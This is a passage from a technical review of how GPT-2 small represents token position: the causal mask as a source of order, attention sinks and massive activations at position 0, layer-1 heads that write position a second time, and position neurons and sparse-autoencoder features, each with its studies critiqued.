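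Without the doubling, the edit made little difference. Yedidia guesses that later heads also read the early previous-token heads, which still pointed to " turtle". The experiment therefore shows that L4H11's signal can determine the answer when amplified, but not that the model depends on L4H11 alone at normal strength. It also covers only one prompt.

### Order from the causal mask alone

Models trained without position vectors can still get position information from the causal mask, and they perform almost as well as models with a learned position table. Haviv and colleagues trained such models at several sizes. The smallest had 125 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 small, and reached a perplexity of 22.15, compared with 22.04 for the same design with a learned table. At 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity was 13.10 without the table and 13.05 with it.

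The model without position vectors still uses word order. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one, the average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. The model probably gets position information from the causal mask, because a masked-word model, which can attend in both directions, had a perplexity of 147 without position vectors and 4 with them.

A single head can't find the previous token this way. Barbero and colleagues prove this with a three-token sequence made up of a beginning-of-text token and then two copies of the same word. Without position information, the two copies have the same key, so a query at the second copy gives both the same weight, which must be below one half. GPT-2's first-layer heads face the same problem when a word occurs twice within one group of averaged rows. The proof covers only a single head, and Barbero and colleagues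 leave open the possibility that several heads in sequence could succeed.

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* proposes how later layers could tell neighbours apart. After one layer of masked attention, the vectors at nearby positions resemble each other because they average almost the same set of earlier tokens. If the token vectors are at right angles and of equal length and the head averages them evenly, the cosine similarity between the average of the first s tokens and that of the first t is

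√(s/t)

when s is smaller than t. For t = 10, the similarity is 0.95 with the average one step back and 0.71 with the average five steps back. A later head that matches similar vectors would therefore favour recent tokens, and a penalty on the current token could do the rest.

The paper measured how often the nearer of two positions has the more similar vector. In six-layer models with 10.6 million parameters, it did about half the time for the token vectors, as expected by chance, and at least 80% of the time after the first layer. Untrained models scored even higher than trained ones, so the pattern comes from the mask and the averaging and needs no learning. The tasks were short exercises, such as adding or reversing digits, with at most 22 tokens of input.

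The signal is strong at such lengths, but the formula predicts that it fades as t grows. For t = 1,000, the similarity is 0.9995 one step back and 0.9990 two steps back. Newer models show a similar concentration near the start. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, 2026) measured how much absolute position affects attention scores in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, which use rotary encoding. Removing the mask cut the effect to between 9% and 35% of its original size. Nearly all of it was in the first 25 positions.

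The mask may also favour the beginning of the text, whereas a previous-token head has to favour the most recent tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes an experiment in which the correct answer depended on an item at the beginning or the end of a sequence. Models with the mask and no position vectors learned to favour the beginning but not the end.

In Yedidia's averaging experiment, GPT-2 small still has position information beyond the causal mask. A position table averaged in groups of 10 still shows which group a token is in, and it keeps the steady drift from which uniform heads could rebuild a finer signal. The experiment shows that the model doesn't need an exact row for each position, but it doesn't test whether L4H11 could find the previous token without any table. A model trained with a table might do much worse without it than a model that never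 had one.

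## Why so much attention goes to the first position

In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, more than half of all attention goes to position 0, whatever token is there. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel measured this effect on texts of 40 tokens. Tokens in the second half of each text gave position 0 an average of 56.3% of their attention. If they had attended evenly to every available token, position 0 would have received 3.4%.

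A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Position 0 works well for this because attending to it adds little to the residual stream. Dial (2025), in *the curious case of the bos token*, found that the key and value vectors at position 0 are much shorter than those at other positions in GPT-2 small's intermediate layers. Kamoda and colleagues cite a measurement from the larger GPT-2 medium, where the first token's value vector is 19.4 times smaller than the average. Attending to position 0 may therefore be mainly a way for a head to do nothing, although some heads also use it to signal position. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, suggest that the first token is used this way because it is the only one that every later token can attend to.

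### The outlier at position 0

The vector at position 0 is almost the same in every text. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, compared GPT-2's vectors for tokens from Wikipedia articles. From the second layer's output through the eleventh's, pairs of tokens at position 0 had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for pairs at other positions.

The similarity comes from a few very large values in the residual stream. Sun and colleagues call a value a massive activation if its size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In some models these values also appear at full stops or words such as "and", but in GPT-2 they appear only at the first token. The largest is in dimension 447, where Dial found a value of about 3,000.

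LayerNorm then shrinks the other values to almost nothing. Suppose one of the 768 numbers is 3,000 and the rest are close to 0. The standard deviation of all 768 is about 108, so LayerNorm turns the 3,000 into about 28 and shrinks a difference of 2 between two ordinary values to 0.02. The next layer's heads therefore receive nearly the same input at position 0 in every text, whichever token is there.

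BERT has related outlier dimensions. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) traces them to the model's first position vector and finds no such outliers in the other position vectors or in the token vectors.

### From row 0 to a high attention score

According to Ran-Milo and colleagues, the first MLP turns row 0 of the position table into a vector with huge values in dimensions 138, 378 and 447. The key matrices and query biases of later layers respond most strongly to the same three dimensions. As a result, nearly every head scores position 0 highly for every query.

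The outlier affects the attention score through the bias term from the first-layer formula, u · x_j. Here u again combines the query bias with the key matrix, but x_j is now the normalised residual stream at position j in a later layer. This term is the same for every query, and Ran-Milo and colleagues found that it is far larger at position 0 than anywhere else.

Suppose u has a value of 1.5 in dimension 447. With the normalised value of 28, this dimension adds 42 to the score of position 0, or about 5.2 after division by 8, which multiplies that position's weight by about 180. If all the scores would otherwise be equal, position 0 would get 82% of the attention in a 40-token text, but only 15% in a 1,000-token text.

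### The effective positional encoding

The large bias term could in principle come from the token at position 0 instead of its position. To separate the two, Ran-Milo and colleagues define the effective positional encoding (EPE) of position i as

EPE_i = p_i + MLP_0(p_i)

where MLP_0 is the first layer's MLP. It is an estimate of what the position embedding contributes to the stream once that MLP has processed it. For position 0, the key computed from the EPE points in nearly the same direction as the query bias in most heads. For other positions, it tends to point away from the bias.

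An MLP isn't linear, so its response to a row alone may differ from what the row adds when a token vector is also present. The researchers therefore computed the difference a row makes for actual tokens:

N_i = [e_i + p_i + MLP_0(e_i + p_i)] − [e_i + MLP_0(e_i)]

The median cosine similarity between EPE_i and N_i was above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at position 0.

However, both quantities leave out the first layer's attention and LayerNorm. When the researchers included these for position 0, the median similarity fell to 0.76. At that similarity, about 42% of the actual signal's squared length is orthogonal to the EPE. Cosine similarity compares only directions, so none of these checks shows that the EPE has the right size.

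### Interventions on the running model

Ran-Milo and colleagues also changed parts of the model and measured the sink again. They used 300 texts, each cut to 40 tokens, with 100 each from film reviews, school mathematics problems and programming tasks. They averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11 (3 to 10 when counted from 0). The table shows how much attention to position 0 remained after each change, as a share of the original 56.3%.

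| Change | Share left | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Replace row 0 with row 1 at position 0 | 3.0% | Being the first token isn't enough |
| Swap the EPE directions of positions 0 and 1 in the first MLP's output | 6.2% | The raw row still in the stream isn't enough |
| Swap the directions of the raw rows in the same output | 99.0% | Not every swap of this kind breaks the sink |
| Erase the token embedding at position 0 | 99.7% | Token identity isn't the cause |
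| Set all query biases to zero | 44.7% | The biases cause much of the sink, but not all |
| Zero the key weights for dimensions 138, 378 and 447 | 65.2% | These dimensions contribute |
| Zero the key weights for three random dimensions | 100.0% | The effect is specific to the three dimensions |
| Skip every MLP | 50.3% | MLPs strengthen the sink |
| Remove all position embeddings | 17.5% | Most of the sink depends on the position table |

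If attention were spread evenly, position 0 would receive about 6% of its baseline attention. Swapping the EPE directions therefore brings position 0 down to almost exactly an even share, and replacing row 0 brings it down to about half of one.

For the swap, the researchers measured the component of the MLP's output at position 0 along that position's EPE direction. They replaced it with a component of the same length along position 1's EPE direction, and did the reverse at position 1. They say that this moves the sink, but the percentages they report cover only attention to position 0, so they don't show how much moved to position 1.

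The 99.0% result from the control with raw rows is less informative than it looks. The control changes only the MLP's output, and row 0 itself reaches later layers without passing through the MLP. If the output contains little of the raw row's direction, the swap changes little and would leave the sink intact anyway.

Half of the sink remains after removing all 12 MLPs, whereas it should nearly disappear if later layers depended entirely on the first MLP's version of row 0. This may be because row 0 already has unusually large values before any MLP processes it. But removing the MLPs also damages the model in many other ways, so the remaining attention may have a different cause from the original sink.

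### Where the outlier grows

According to Dial, dimension 447 grows later than the EPE account might suggest. It suddenly reaches its full size in the MLP of layer 2, which is the third layer if Dial counts from 0, as the post's other labels suggest. That MLP has unusually large output weights and an unusually large output bias for dimension 447.

The two accounts are compatible if the first MLP produces a recognisable signal that the later one amplifies. Changing the first MLP's output would then remove the sink even though most of the growth happens afterwards. Timkey and van Schijndel's figures support this order, since the vectors at position 0 already point the same way after the second layer. Ran-Milo and colleagues also saw later MLPs process the position signal similarly, though more weakly. Neither study tested the two stages separately.

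Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a trigger of this kind in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They found that in each model, one fixed channel in the input to one MLP determines whether massive activations appear. In their theory, the output grows quadratically with the input. The theory can't apply unchanged to GPT-2, because the output of a strongly active GPT-2 neuron grows only in proportion to its input.

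Dial also tested the outlier's effect on attention, using one short prompt. Slightly raising dimension 447 at position 0 after LayerNorm increased attention to that position for 99.9% of the combinations of head and later position in layers 4 to 11. Lowering it had the opposite effect. Dial infers that if training favours more attention to the sink in any of these heads, it pushes this dimension's value up. This may explain why the value became so large, but the value isn't stable. It fell from 3,000 to 1,000 when Dial continued training the released model, possibly because the optimiser had restarted.

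### A different cause in the first layer

The first layer can also favour position 0, even though the massive activations don't exist yet when it computes its attention scores. Kamoda and colleagues trace this to row 0's high variance, which makes LayerNorm divide the vector at position 0 by a larger number. The position part of position 0's score is negative before this division, so dividing by a larger number raises it closer to zero.

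Suppose two tokens both score −30 before the division. Dividing the first score by 1 leaves it at −30, while dividing the second by 5 raises it to −6. After the usual division by 8, the scores differ by 3, so the second token gets about 20 times as much weight.

This sink weakens as the text gets longer, because the rising bias–position term eventually lifts the scores of nearby tokens above that of position 0. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that the first layer may not need a sink in longer texts. Their explanation doesn't conflict with the EPE account, because Ran-Milo and colleagues excluded the first three layers from their measurements.

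### The attention that remains

Removing the query biases leaves 44.7% of the sink, but this percentage probably understates how much of the cause remains. In a single head with the average weights, a score drop of about 1.3 would lower attention to position 0 from 56.3% to 25.1%, the level after removing the query biases. Lowering it to 1.7%, the level after replacing row 0, would take a drop of about 4.3. By this rough measure, the query biases supply less than a third of the score advantage that depends on row 0. The true share could differ, because heads vary and this estimate treats them as one average head.

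Ran-Milo and colleagues leave the other contributing factors to future work. One candidate is the part of the residual stream that all tokens share. Dial found that the residual stream vectors at different positions in a text have cosine similarities above 0.5. After multiplication by W_Q, their shared part would act like a second query bias. Dial also found that nearly all queries from layer 4 onwards point towards the key direction of dimension 447. But those queries include the actual query bias, so the result doesn't show how much the shared part adds.

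GPT-2's predictions hardly depend on its massive activations. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) set these activations to zero where they first appear. GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 30.42 to 30.57, while LLaMA-2-7B's rose from 5.13 to almost 9,000. The test didn't measure attention after the change, so it doesn't show whether GPT-2 can do without a sink. It may also have left smaller outliers in place, which LayerNorm would have scaled up once the largest was gone.

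### Sinks without the same parts

Other models form attention sinks without the components that GPT-2 small uses. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite examples without query biases, without MLPs and without any position encoding. Owen and colleagues retrained GPT-2 small's design without bias terms. Massive activations still appeared in layer 2, and attention concentrated on the first token from layer 3 onward.

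To give the model a dedicated place to put unneeded attention, Sun and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 in which each head has one extra learned key and value that don't belong to any token. Most of the attention went to the extra key instead, and the massive activations disappeared. After about 2 billion training tokens, the model predicted text as well as the standard version. Fixing the extra key and value at zero did not prevent massive activations. Owen and colleagues reproduced the main result with 50 billion tokens, but their model scored consistently lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings.

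A sink at position 0 doesn't need massive activations either. Dial trained a GPT-2 model that replaces the vector at position 0 with a separate learned one after every MLP. The replacement values stayed between −3 and 3, and position 0 still received substantial attention. Even values this small can dominate after LayerNorm if most of the other numbers in the vector are close to zero.

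## Heads in layer 1 that write position again

Adler and colleagues found three heads in GPT-2 small (L1H3, L1H8 and L2H7) that give most of their attention to the first token but still produce an output that changes steadily with the position of the current token. L1H2 and L1H10 produce a similar signal while attending to other tokens. The position embedding is already in the residual stream when these five heads run, so they write position a second time, mostly in directions that the position table hardly uses.

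These are five of the seven heads that differ most from their average attention between pairs of tokens. An earlier survey, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), broke the heads' outputs into learned features and labelled L1H8 as tracking long-range context, though it could only weakly attribute those features to the head. A feature that is active only late in a text could be given that label even if it responds only to position.

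### Isolating the position signal

What a head writes depends partly on the current token. To remove this part, Adler and colleagues average the head's output over all occurrences of the same token and subtract the average:

Δ = z − z̄_s

Here z is the head's output at one occurrence of token s, and z̄_s is its mean output for that token. Suppose a head writes a single number. For " the" it writes 5, 7 and 9 at positions 20, 100 and 180, and for " was" it writes 1, 3 and 5 at the same positions. An output of 5 could come from " the" at position 20 or " was" at position 180. Subtracting each token's mean, 7 for " the" and 3 for " was", leaves −2, 0 and 2 for both tokens.

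The surrounding text can also affect Δ, so position may explain only part of its variance. Over positions 8 to 191, a linear function of the current position's row in the table explains 61% to 67% of the variance of Δ in the five heads, and at most 13% in the other layer-1 heads. Predicting position from Δ is a weaker test, because it can succeed even when position has only a small effect on Δ. For example, position can be predicted fairly well from Δ in L2H1 (an R² of 0.56, where 1 is perfect), although it explains no more than 4% of the variance of Δ in that head.

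The 61% to 67% is better read as the share of the output that depends on position, in whatever form, because the linear fit doesn't show that the heads copy the table. The analysis covers only 184 positions, and each row of the table has 768 numbers. If those rows are linearly independent, a linear map can turn them into any 184 outputs, so an unrestricted fit would work for any signal that depends only on position.

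Even that share is uncertain. Adler and colleagues also fitted Δ with a quadratic and a few slow waves, and in that fit position explains 90% to 99% of the variance. An unrestricted fit to independent rows should explain at least as much as the smooth curves, so the two fits must differ in their data or in how they limit the regression. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

### Absolute position or distance

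L1H10 appears to write absolute position rather than the distance between the current token and the one it attends to. It attends across the whole text, at distances from 0 to 161, so a distance signal should be detectable if there were one. Absolute position explains 66% of the variance of its Δ. Distance explains 26%, but only because tokens later in a text can attend further back, and adding it to the position fit gives no improvement.

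L1H2 usually attends to the previous token, so a distance signal would be almost constant. Yet 67% of the head's variance follows absolute position. L1H3, L1H8 and L2H7 attend mainly to the first token at 90% to 100% of positions. The distance to the first token equals the absolute position, so no regression can separate the two for these heads.

The evidence supports the claim that the output of these five heads depends on the position of the current token. The paper's main text makes a broader claim, that all five heads move the position of the attended token. This can't be right for the three heads that attend to the first token, which is always at position 0. L1H2 usually attends to the previous token, whose position is nearly the same as the current one.

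### The gate on the first token

The value vector at position 0 is the same for every later query in a text, so the heads can't be reading the current position from it. The position signal comes from how much of that vector they take. If a(p) is the attention from position p to the first token, the output is

z_p = a(p) v_0 + (1 − a(p)) w_p

where v_0 is the first token's value and w_p is the weighted average of the other values, both converted to the residual stream. Adler and colleagues call this mechanism a gate. The table works through it with invented numbers, v_0 = (4, 0) and w_p fixed at (0, 2).

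| Position | Attention to first token | Output | Output minus its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | (3.8, 0.1) | (0.3, −0.15) |
| 70 | 90% | (3.6, 0.2) | (0.1, −0.05) |
| 130 | 85% | (3.4, 0.3) | (−0.1, 0.05) |
| 190 | 80% | (3.2, 0.4) | (−0.3, 0.15) |

The head mixes two constant vectors in proportions that identify the position. After subtraction, the outputs lie on a line and pass through zero halfway, so they are longest at both ends. The three real heads behave similarly. Their signal moves steadily from one sign to the other along the main direction and is shortest in the middle. A second direction bends the signal into a smooth curve.

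In the real heads, position determines the attention to the first token almost completely.

| Head | Attention to first token as position rises | Share of its variance explained by position | Share of Δ's variance explained by this attention alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1H3 | Falls | 99.6% | 36% |
| L1H8 | Falls | 93.5% | 23% |
| L2H7 | Rises | 91.1% | 41% |

For L1H3, the words of the text account for at most 0.4% of the variance in this attention. The last column is lower because w_p also changes. As position increases, the heads redistribute their remaining attention among nearby tokens, which produces most of the rest of the position signal. Those tokens have their own position embeddings, so a head may copy some position information from them even though it gets none from the first token.

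The construction by Kazemnejad and colleagues for models without position vectors has the same form, but there attention to the first token falls only because more tokens share the total. Adler and colleagues attribute the fall in GPT-2 to the current token's position embedding, which enters the query and changes the first token's score.

Sharing alone could still explain much of the fall in L1H3 and L1H8. If the first token's weight before normalisation is always 200 times that of any other token, it gets 95% of the attention at position 10 and 51% at position 190, with no position information in the query. The regression can't separate these causes, because both depend only on position. In L2H7 the attention rises, which sharing can't produce, so the scores there must change with position.

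Haviv and colleagues conjecture that models trained without position vectors learn position by estimating how many tokens they can attend to. They found that position information builds up over the first few layers of such models, which is also where GPT-2's five heads are. One could test whether the same happens in GPT-2 by giving the token at position 190 the position embedding for position 10. If L1H3's attention to the first token hardly changed, the number of available tokens would be the main cause of that attention.

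### New directions in the residual stream

The five heads write position mostly in directions that the position embedding table doesn't use, so they are not simply amplifying the embedding already in the stream. Ten principal components contain 99.8% of the variance of the table's rows 8 to 191. These ten directions contain 0.2% of L1H8's position signal, 2.3% of L1H3's, 5.0% of L1H2's, 7.1% of L1H10's and 18.8% of L2H7's. A random direction would have on average 10/768, or 1.3%, of its squared length there, so L2H7 overlaps with the table far more than chance predicts.

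Each head's new position signal is between 0.97 and 1.90 times as large as the table's variation over these positions. For each head, two directions carry 97% to 98% of the signal. The heads share some of these directions, and 85% of L1H10's position signal lies in the directions that L1H2 uses. L1H8 and L2H7 use almost entirely different directions.

Adler and colleagues compared the heads' output only with the raw position embedding table, so directions that look new in that comparison may already be in the residual stream. The MLP in layer 0 transforms the position embeddings before they reach layer 1, as *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* describes. If that MLP already writes position in the directions that L1H8 uses, then L1H8 is amplifying the MLP's signal. Comparing the heads' output with the average position signal just before layer 1 would settle whether the directions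 are new.

### Removing the second signal

To test whether the model uses the new signal, Adler and colleagues found 20 directions that contain 88% of the variance in the five heads' combined output. They removed these directions from the heads' outputs while the model ran and left the original position embeddings in place. The loss (the average negative natural log of the probability the model gives to the actual next token) rose by 0.0117. Removing the same directions from other layer-1 heads raised it by 0.0003, and removing 20 random directions raised it by 0.0011.

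The effect is tiny in absolute terms. A loss increase of 0.0117 raises perplexity by about 1.2% and would lower a 30% probability for the correct token to 29.7%. When Adler and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head with a prediction from average attention, the loss on ordinary text rose by 2.36, about 200 times as much.

The controls also may make the effect look more specific than it is. Twenty random directions contain only about 2.6% of a random vector's squared length, whereas the 20 chosen ones contain most of the variation in what these heads write. The other layer-1 heads write little in the chosen directions. Both controls therefore remove much less from the stream than the main test. A stricter control would remove equally large components that don't vary with position.

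As described, the procedure removes the heads' average output along these directions as well as the position signal. In the invented example, this average is (3.5, 0.25), while position changes the first number by only 0.3 either way. Later layers may depend on the average. Replacing each output with its average over positions would remove only the position signal, and the loss might then rise by less than 0.0117.

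The increase differs by the kind of token the model has to predict:

| Token to predict | Change in loss |
|---|---|
| Part of a number | +0.028 |
| Start of a word | +0.016 |
| Punctuation | +0.002 |
| Continuation of a word | −0.006 |

Adler and colleagues conclude that the signal helps the model continue sequences, such as numbered lists, and doesn't help it join word pieces. The result for word pieces is unsurprising, because the main heads that join them are in layer 0 and run before this signal exists. The experiment doesn't fully support the claim about sequences, because it doesn't separate list items from other numbers in web text, such as prices, dates and scores. Even for numbers, a probability of 30% would fall only to 29.2%.

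The removal changed attention most in layer 2 and less in each deeper layer. L2H7 runs in parallel with the other layer-2 heads and can't affect them, so the changes in layer 2 must come from removing the four layer-1 heads. L2H2 and L2H4 plausibly use the signal, because these previous-token heads depend on scores that rise with position.

A second proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues describes how a later head can turn such a signal into a preference for nearby tokens. Suppose the stream contains the position as a plain number. The head forms the query (1, −t) at position t and the key (i, 1) at position i, and their dot product is

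1 · i + (−t) · 1 = i − t

The score is highest for the nearest token and falls by 1 with each step back. If the signal kept rising but by unequal amounts, like the one from the gate, the score would fall unevenly but still favour recent tokens.

### Possible reasons for writing position twice

Adler and colleagues suggest three advantages of a second position signal and label them as interpretation. The signal gives later heads position information without token content. Each head can also strengthen or weaken its signal without changing the embedding. And because the gate depends on softmax, it can stretch the scale at some positions and compress it at others, for example to separate early positions more sharply than late ones.

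The first of these assumes that the table's signal is mixed with token content, but the two are well separated at the model's input. The first layer may mix them before layer 1 reads the stream, but the paper doesn't measure this. The third is more specific and easier to test. If the reshaped scale matters, a head that reads the new signal should separate some positions better than it could from the table alone.

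Part of the signal may also be a by-product. If a head's attention to the first token drifts with position, its output drifts too, whether or not a later head uses it. The small rise in loss is consistent with the model using only a fraction of what these heads write.

Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with rotary encoding, has no comparable group of early heads. Adler and colleagues attribute this to rotary encoding, which keeps absolute position out of the value vectors. That explains why a head couldn't copy position from the tokens it attends to, but it doesn't rule out a gate, because even in GPT-2 the gate's value vector contains no information about the current position. A rotary head's attention to the first token can still vary with distance, and distance from the first token is the same as absolute position.

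### Whether position leaves its original subspace

Yedidia's measurements seem to contradict the idea of a large signal in new directions. At layer 2, the three main directions of the extended positional embedding are within 8 to 10 degrees of the table's. If a new signal at right angles to the original rose and fell with it and was equally large, the direction of greatest variation would turn by 45 degrees. A turn of only 10 degrees would limit the new signal to about 18% of the original's size, yet Adler and colleagues report that each head's signal is about as large as the original or larger.

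The range of positions could account for much of the difference. Yedidia used all 1,024 positions, and Adler and colleagues used 184. A steady drift varies about 5.6 times as much over the longer range. The gate's signal can't keep growing like this, because attention stays between 0 and 1. If this new signal were as large as the drift over the short range and levelled off after position 191, it would be only about 18% as large as the drift over the full range, which corresponds to a turn of 10 degrees. This argument applies only to the drift, because the circular part of the helix doesn't keep growing.

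The shorter range, positions 8 to 191, also overrepresents the start of the table. Half of its positions are among the first 100, whose rows vary in different directions from the later ones. A comparison based on this range may therefore not hold for the rest of the table.

The two studies also measured different things. Adler and colleagues looked only at what five heads add to the stream, while Yedidia looked at the whole stream, which still contains the original embedding. Comparing only the three strongest directions can miss a signal in the fourth or fifth. The heads' signals may also partly cancel in the stream, particularly those of L1H2 and L1H10, which share directions.

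Yedidia's input was also a single repeated token, whereas Adler and colleagues used ordinary text. Repetition can change what these heads do. When Adler and colleagues gave the model passages twice in a row, L2H7's departure from its average behaviour fell from 0.395 to 0.166, though the figures for the layer-1 heads changed by only 0.04 to 0.06.

Both findings can therefore hold, but nobody has shown that they do. A direct test would average the stream just before layer 2 at each position over many ordinary texts and measure how much of the variation between positions lies in the table's main directions. If the heads' combined signal is at right angles to the original, that share should be about 50% if the two are equally large and about 97% if the heads' signal is only 18% as large. Removing the four layer-1 heads' position signals and measuring again would show how much of the variation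 outside the table's main directions comes from those heads. Repeating the test for positions 8 to 191 and 8 to 1023, with ordinary text and with a single repeated token, would separate the effect of the position range from the effect of the input.

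## Neurons and learned features that respond to position

Some of GPT-2 small's MLP neurons are active over a certain range of positions, such as 100 to 200, almost regardless of the words there. Like the layer-1 heads, they turn a position signal already in the residual stream into a new one.

### How a neuron reads the curve

A neuron multiplies the normalised residual stream by its input weights and adds a constant. If the position vectors lie on a helix, they contribute a sine wave plus a straight line to this sum. The weights determine the height of the wave, where its peaks fall and how steep the line is. The activation function, GELU, moves most negative values close to zero, so with a sufficiently negative constant, only the tops of the wave produce a large output.

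For example, take a helix that turns 0.9 degrees per position, or once every 400 positions. Suppose a neuron's weights point towards position 150 on the circle, and its input at position t is

4 cos(0.9°(t − 150)) − 3

The neuron in the last two columns of the table also responds to the drift along the axis, which lowers its input by 0.004 for each position after 150.

| Position | Input, circle only | Output | Input with drift | Output |
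|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −3.00 | 0.00 | −2.60 | −0.01 |
| 100 | −0.17 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 150 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 200 | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.37 | −0.13 |
| 350 | −7.00 | 0.00 | −7.80 | 0.00 |
| 550 | 1.00 | 0.84 | −0.60 | −0.16 |
| 950 | 1.00 | 0.84 | −2.20 | −0.03 |

The neuron that reads only the circle has a positive input from position 104 to 196 and again on each later turn. The drift removes these later peaks.

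The token vector also adds to the neuron's input. If it adds 0.2, each edge of the active range moves by about 5 positions. A change in LayerNorm's scaling would matter more. If the scaling shrank the wave by 14%, the output at position 150 would fall from 0.84 to about 0.3, because the neuron would still subtract 3. According to *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2*, the scaling before the first MLP is fairly stable, so this effect is probably small there.

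### Position neurons in OPT and GPT-2

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, developed a test for position neurons on Meta's OPT models, a separate family from GPT-2. They recorded how often each neuron is active at each position in Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and code. If f_t is this frequency at position t, f is its average and T is the number of positions, the mutual information between activity and position is

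I = (1/T) Σ_t [ f_t log(f_t / f) + (1 − f_t) log((1 − f_t) / (1 − f)) ]

The score is zero if the neuron is equally active everywhere. Voita and colleagues counted neurons that score above 0.05. With natural logarithms, a neuron that is always active in one fixed tenth of the window and nowhere else scores 0.33. A neuron that is active 50% of the time in the first half and 30% in the second scores 0.02, which is below the threshold. The test can also miss neurons that mark the start of a text. In OPT's window of 2,048 tokens, a neuron active at exactly the first 10 positions scores only 0.03, although position completely determines its activity.

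In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied the same measure to GPT-2 and found position neurons with a variety of patterns, mostly in layers 0 to 2. They used 512-token texts and Stanford's retrained models rather than OpenAI's original. The paper doesn't give the total number of position neurons.

Some position neurons recur across training runs. Stanford trained five copies of each model from different random starting values. Gurnee and colleagues took each neuron in one copy, found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated with it most strongly, and averaged those correlations. They then subtracted a baseline made by randomly mixing the other copies' neurons, and called a neuron universal if the result was above 0.5. In the small model, 4.16% of neurons were universal, or about 1,500 of 36,864, and the paper plots 20 position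 neurons among them.

High correlations are easier to get for position than for most properties of text. Two neurons whose activations both rise steadily through the context window will correlate strongly even if their models use them differently. The result shows that different training runs produce similar position neurons, but not that these neurons have the same function.

Gurnee and colleagues find it surprising that these neurons exist, since training could have put their output directly into the position table. One possible reason is that a neuron can give later layers a new position signal without changing the input to the first layer's heads, which read the table but run before any MLP.

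In the smallest OPT model, which is about the size of GPT-2 small, ten second-layer neurons together cover the whole context window. Each neuron is active over ranges of positions that recur at intervals, and the ten patterns are shifted copies of one another. OPT models with 6.7 billion parameters or more have no such oscillating neurons, and Voita and colleagues infer from this that larger models rely less on exact absolute position.

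Neurons can oscillate with position even if the similarities between rows of the position embedding table aren't periodic. Luo and Love found no periodic pattern in the smallest OPT model's table, but the first layer changes the residual stream before the second-layer neurons read it, and could introduce oscillations. The table itself could also oscillate in particular directions, which an average over all pairs of rows can hide.

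Voita and colleagues also trained their own models of this size. Oscillating neurons were present after 300,000 training batches but not after 150,000. A model trained without position vectors had no oscillating neurons after 300,000 batches. It did learn neurons that respond to whether a position is before or after some point, which fits the rougher position signal from the causal mask.

### Whether the model uses these neurons

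These measurements show that the neurons' activity correlates with position, but not that the model uses it. A later paper, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), set the outputs of universal neurons to zero. This changed the model's predictions and suggests that universal neurons in the early layers are especially important. Removing non-universal neurons changed the predictions little. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of position neurons, because the most common universal neurons respond to a single word and also appear mainly in the first two layers.

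The best evidence that GPT-2 small uses position information from an MLP comes from position 0. Swapping part of the first MLP's output there with the corresponding part at position 1 removed nearly all of the attention sink. Neither Voita and colleagues nor Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect of removing position neurons. One could test this, as with the layer-1 heads, by replacing each neuron's output with its average over all positions, then measuring the loss and the attention of the previous-token heads.

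### Position features in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large set. These directions are called features. The autoencoder computes each feature's activity as a weighted sum of the model's activations, then sets negative results to zero. Training discourages it from using many features at once.

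Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, studied an autoencoder with 24,576 features for GPT-2 small's input vectors. They could test it on every combination of a token and a position. They averaged each feature's activity over all tokens at each position and used the highest average as its position score. Only about 50 features had high scores. The activity of these features varied little between tokens, and almost no feature responded to both position and token identity.

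Most position features cover a range of positions. Before negative values are set to zero, their activity follows a near-sine wave that becomes positive only once, much like the input of the neuron with drift above. The first few positions have their own features, sometimes several each. This fits the embedding table, whose early rows are more widely spaced.

The 50 features cover only the first 128 positions, because the autoencoder was trained on texts of that length. At later positions, features for much earlier ranges became active again, and the reconstruction was worse than a random vector of similar length. Some token features also failed, such as one for arrows like "->" that became active on the token "leep" late in a text. The position features may become active again because the position embeddings follow a helix. A weighted sum that peaks once in the first 128 positions can peak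 again on a later turn of the helix, and training on short texts did not penalize the second peak.

### Separate units or pieces of one curve

Beyond the first few positions, these features are probably pieces of one continuous curve. Adjacent rows are very similar, so nothing in the table makes positions 60 to 75 a more natural unit than positions 65 to 80. Chughtai and Lau warn that even an accurate description of each feature leaves out how the features are arranged relative to one another. They expect the number of position features to change predictably with the size of the autoencoder.

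*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports this kind of division in autoencoders trained on points from a circle. Larger autoencoders cut the circle into more arcs, which reduced their loss slightly, and the loss levelled off only after dozens of features. An autoencoder may use its capacity on a common curve instead of finding rarer features. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million features found only 3 million distinct ones because most of the rest represented a single curve.

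Position is an extreme case because every token has one. Yet only about 0.2% of the features in Chughtai and Lau's autoencoder were position features, so the problem is not severe at that size. In another experiment by Michaud and colleagues, the points also varied in distance from the centre, and further division soon stopped helping. GPT-2's table is more like the plain circle, because each position has exactly one vector. A larger autoencoder trained on full windows might therefore divide the curve much more finely.

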